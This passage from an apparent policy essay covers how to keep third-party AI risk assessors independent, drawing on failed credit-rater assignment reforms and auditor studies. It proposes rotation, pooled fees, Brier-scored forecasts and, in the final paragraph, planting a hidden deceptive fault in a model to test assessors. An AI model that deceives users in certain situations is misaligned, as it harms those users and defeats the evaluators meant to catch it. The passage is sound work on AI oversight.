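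The helpful conditions are also mostly missing for AI. Assessors may never learn whether their catastrophe estimates were right, there are almost no penalties, and the profession is too young to have strong norms, though standards such as AEF-1 may help create them.

Disclosure can still help. An assessor who has to reveal a tie may give it up, and a regulator that knows about a tie can disqualify the assessor. Disclosure helps least when readers have to correct for the tie themselves. Someone who learns that the assessor who made a 0.05% estimate has friends at the developer still doesn't know whether to raise it to 0.06% or 0.5%.

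### The plan for a board to assign credit raters

The United States came close to taking the choice of rating agency away from bond issuers after the 2008 crisis. In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment by Democrat Al Franken and Republican Roger Wicker. It would have created a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to choose which agency gave the first rating to each structured product (the class of securities that includes CDOs).

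According to *Credit Rating Agency Review Board* (Dyess, 2015), the amendment passed by a wide majority, but an outcry from the rating industry led Congress to remove it from the final Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939F of the act instead required the SEC to study the idea and report within two years. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", using the Senate's design unless it found a better one. The section set no deadline for the system (US Code, *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*, 2020).

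The SEC's December 2012 report covered three options, according to the law firm Orrick: an assignment system, changes to an existing programme that encouraged agencies to rate securities without being hired, and other ways of paying agencies. The SEC did not choose between them and recommended a roundtable discussion.

The report raised doubts about the Senate's plan. Issuers could still shop around for extra ratings to publish alongside the assigned one. Some agencies might refuse to take part, and the market might change little even if most joined. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* had estimated in 2011 that three agencies produced about 94% of the outstanding ratings of structured products, so a board would have had few experienced firms to choose from.

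DBRS, a smaller rival of the big three that might have gained business from a board, told the SEC that a central system for hiring agencies was "neither necessary nor appropriate". Carrier Management (2013) reported that more than 25 experts attended the roundtable in May 2013. They reached no consensus, and no action seemed imminent, according to the Star Tribune's *Franken's plan for ratings reform finds no SEC consensus* (2013). Franken was still pressing the issue in the Senate that July.

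Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* found that six years after the act passed, the SEC had neither set up the system nor endorsed an alternative. It recommended that the SEC assign agencies at random, but only for structured products, where a few large clients had the most power over the agencies. The act's instruction to the SEC was still in the US Code in April 2026.

Some criticisms of the plan were sound. Dyess thought a board was the best available way to separate issuers from their raters, though he warned that it would bring new conflicts of interest and that smaller agencies would need help to gain experience. But none of the objections shows that assignment would have produced worse ratings. The plan failed because the industry opposed it and the law let the regulator put off a decision indefinitely.

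The FRONTIER Act could run into the same problem, because it leaves the rules on verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest to an official. If Congress wanted to assign AI verifiers, it would be safer to write the assignment method into the law and set a date for it to take effect even if the official does nothing.

### Assigning AI assessors by lot

Evidence from Gujarat and Italy reasonably supports assigning assessors at random, but this requires several assessors who can do the same job. The four organisations in OpenAI's pilot have different specialities, so it would make little sense to choose at random between a group that studies deception and a company that analyses models' inner workings.

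Even so, a regulator could get part of the benefit without a real lottery, because the reforms in Gujarat and Italy also stopped clients from rewarding a lenient auditor with more work. It could assign one qualified organisation to a developer for three years, forbid the developer to end the arrangement, and then move the organisation to a different developer. The assessor could not earn a renewal by being lenient. However, with each move it would lose some of the knowledge it had built up, which may be a serious drawback when the systems are so complicated.

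The Italian results also suggest excluding assessors with close social ties to the developer. That is difficult in a field where METR shares a building with some AI company employees, but the regulator could at least bar people from assessing their friends' work.

The SEC's worry about extra ratings applies to AI too. A developer that disliked its assigned assessor could hire a more lenient one and publicise the lower estimate. The law could allow this, since the second assessor might be right, but require that only the assigned assessor's estimate be compared with the tolerance limit.

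### Paying from a common fund

Pooled fees would help most with licensed verifiers that depend on developers for income. They would change less for METR and Transluce, which already refuse developers' fees but still need an invitation.

The size of the fee matters as well as its source. Gujarat's reformers paid nearly twice the usual price so that auditors could afford to take the measurements. An underfunded AI assessor might run a few standard tests and rely on the developer's account for everything else, which would favour the developer even if the assessor didn't want to please it. A common fund could pay enough for a thorough investigation and help new assessors get started.

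It could also make assessors less dependent on charitable donors. Some donors fund AI safety work because they fear a catastrophe, and they might prefer a high risk estimate.

### Re-checking an estimate that nobody can measure

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because the engineers could return to the same chimney and measure the smoke again. Nobody can measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. A second assessor can produce another estimate, but if one assessor estimates 0.05% and the other 1%, the gap doesn't show which is wrong.

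Paying assessors for agreeing with a second opinion could do harm. Each would try to guess what the other would say, and those more worried about the risk might lower their estimates to avoid standing out. Before 2008, Moody's and S&P often agreed by moving towards the more lenient view, even though nobody was paying them to agree.

Regulators can still re-check some of the evidence behind an estimate, by repeating a test or reading the original answers to a staff survey. They can also ask the assessor to break the estimate into steps. For example, an assessor might estimate a 10% chance that a capable terrorist group will try to use a model, a 20% chance that it will get past the safeguards, and a 10% chance that it will then cause a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give an overall estimate of 0.2%. A second team could test the safeguards, and if it put the chance of getting past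 them at 60%, the overall estimate would rise to 0.6%. The other two figures would still be matters of opinion, and an assessor who wanted a low overall estimate could lower those instead.

Another substitute is to score assessors on predictions that can be checked within months. Suppose an assessor gives each of 20 models a 5% chance of a serious breach of its safeguards in the first month, when the true chance is 20%. The assessor would expect one breach, but there would be about four. If 5% were right, the chance of four or more breaches would be less than 2%, so the regulator would have good reason to doubt the assessor. An equally lenient estimate of the risk of catastrophe could easily go unnoticed over the same 20 releases.

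A regulator could tie pay to the Brier score of these predictions, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In this example, the honest forecast of 20% would average 0.16 and the lenient one about 0.18. An assessor can't improve its expected score by reporting a figure it doesn't believe, so the payment would reward honesty as well as skill.

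But accurate short-term forecasts are only indirect evidence that an assessor's catastrophe estimates are accurate, since experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on short-term questions. An assessor could also forecast breaches carefully, knowing those forecasts would be scored, but bias the catastrophe estimate because it couldn't be. Someone other than the developer would also have to choose the questions, since the developer might choose only easy ones.

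Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that could avoid part of this problem, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could do this with AI by giving assessors a version of a model with a hidden fault, such as a tendency to deceive users in certain situations. Because the regulator would know about the fault, the test would catch assessors who carelessly missed it or kept quiet about it, provided they couldn't tell planted faults from real ones. It still wouldn't show how likely a real fault was to end in catastrophe.
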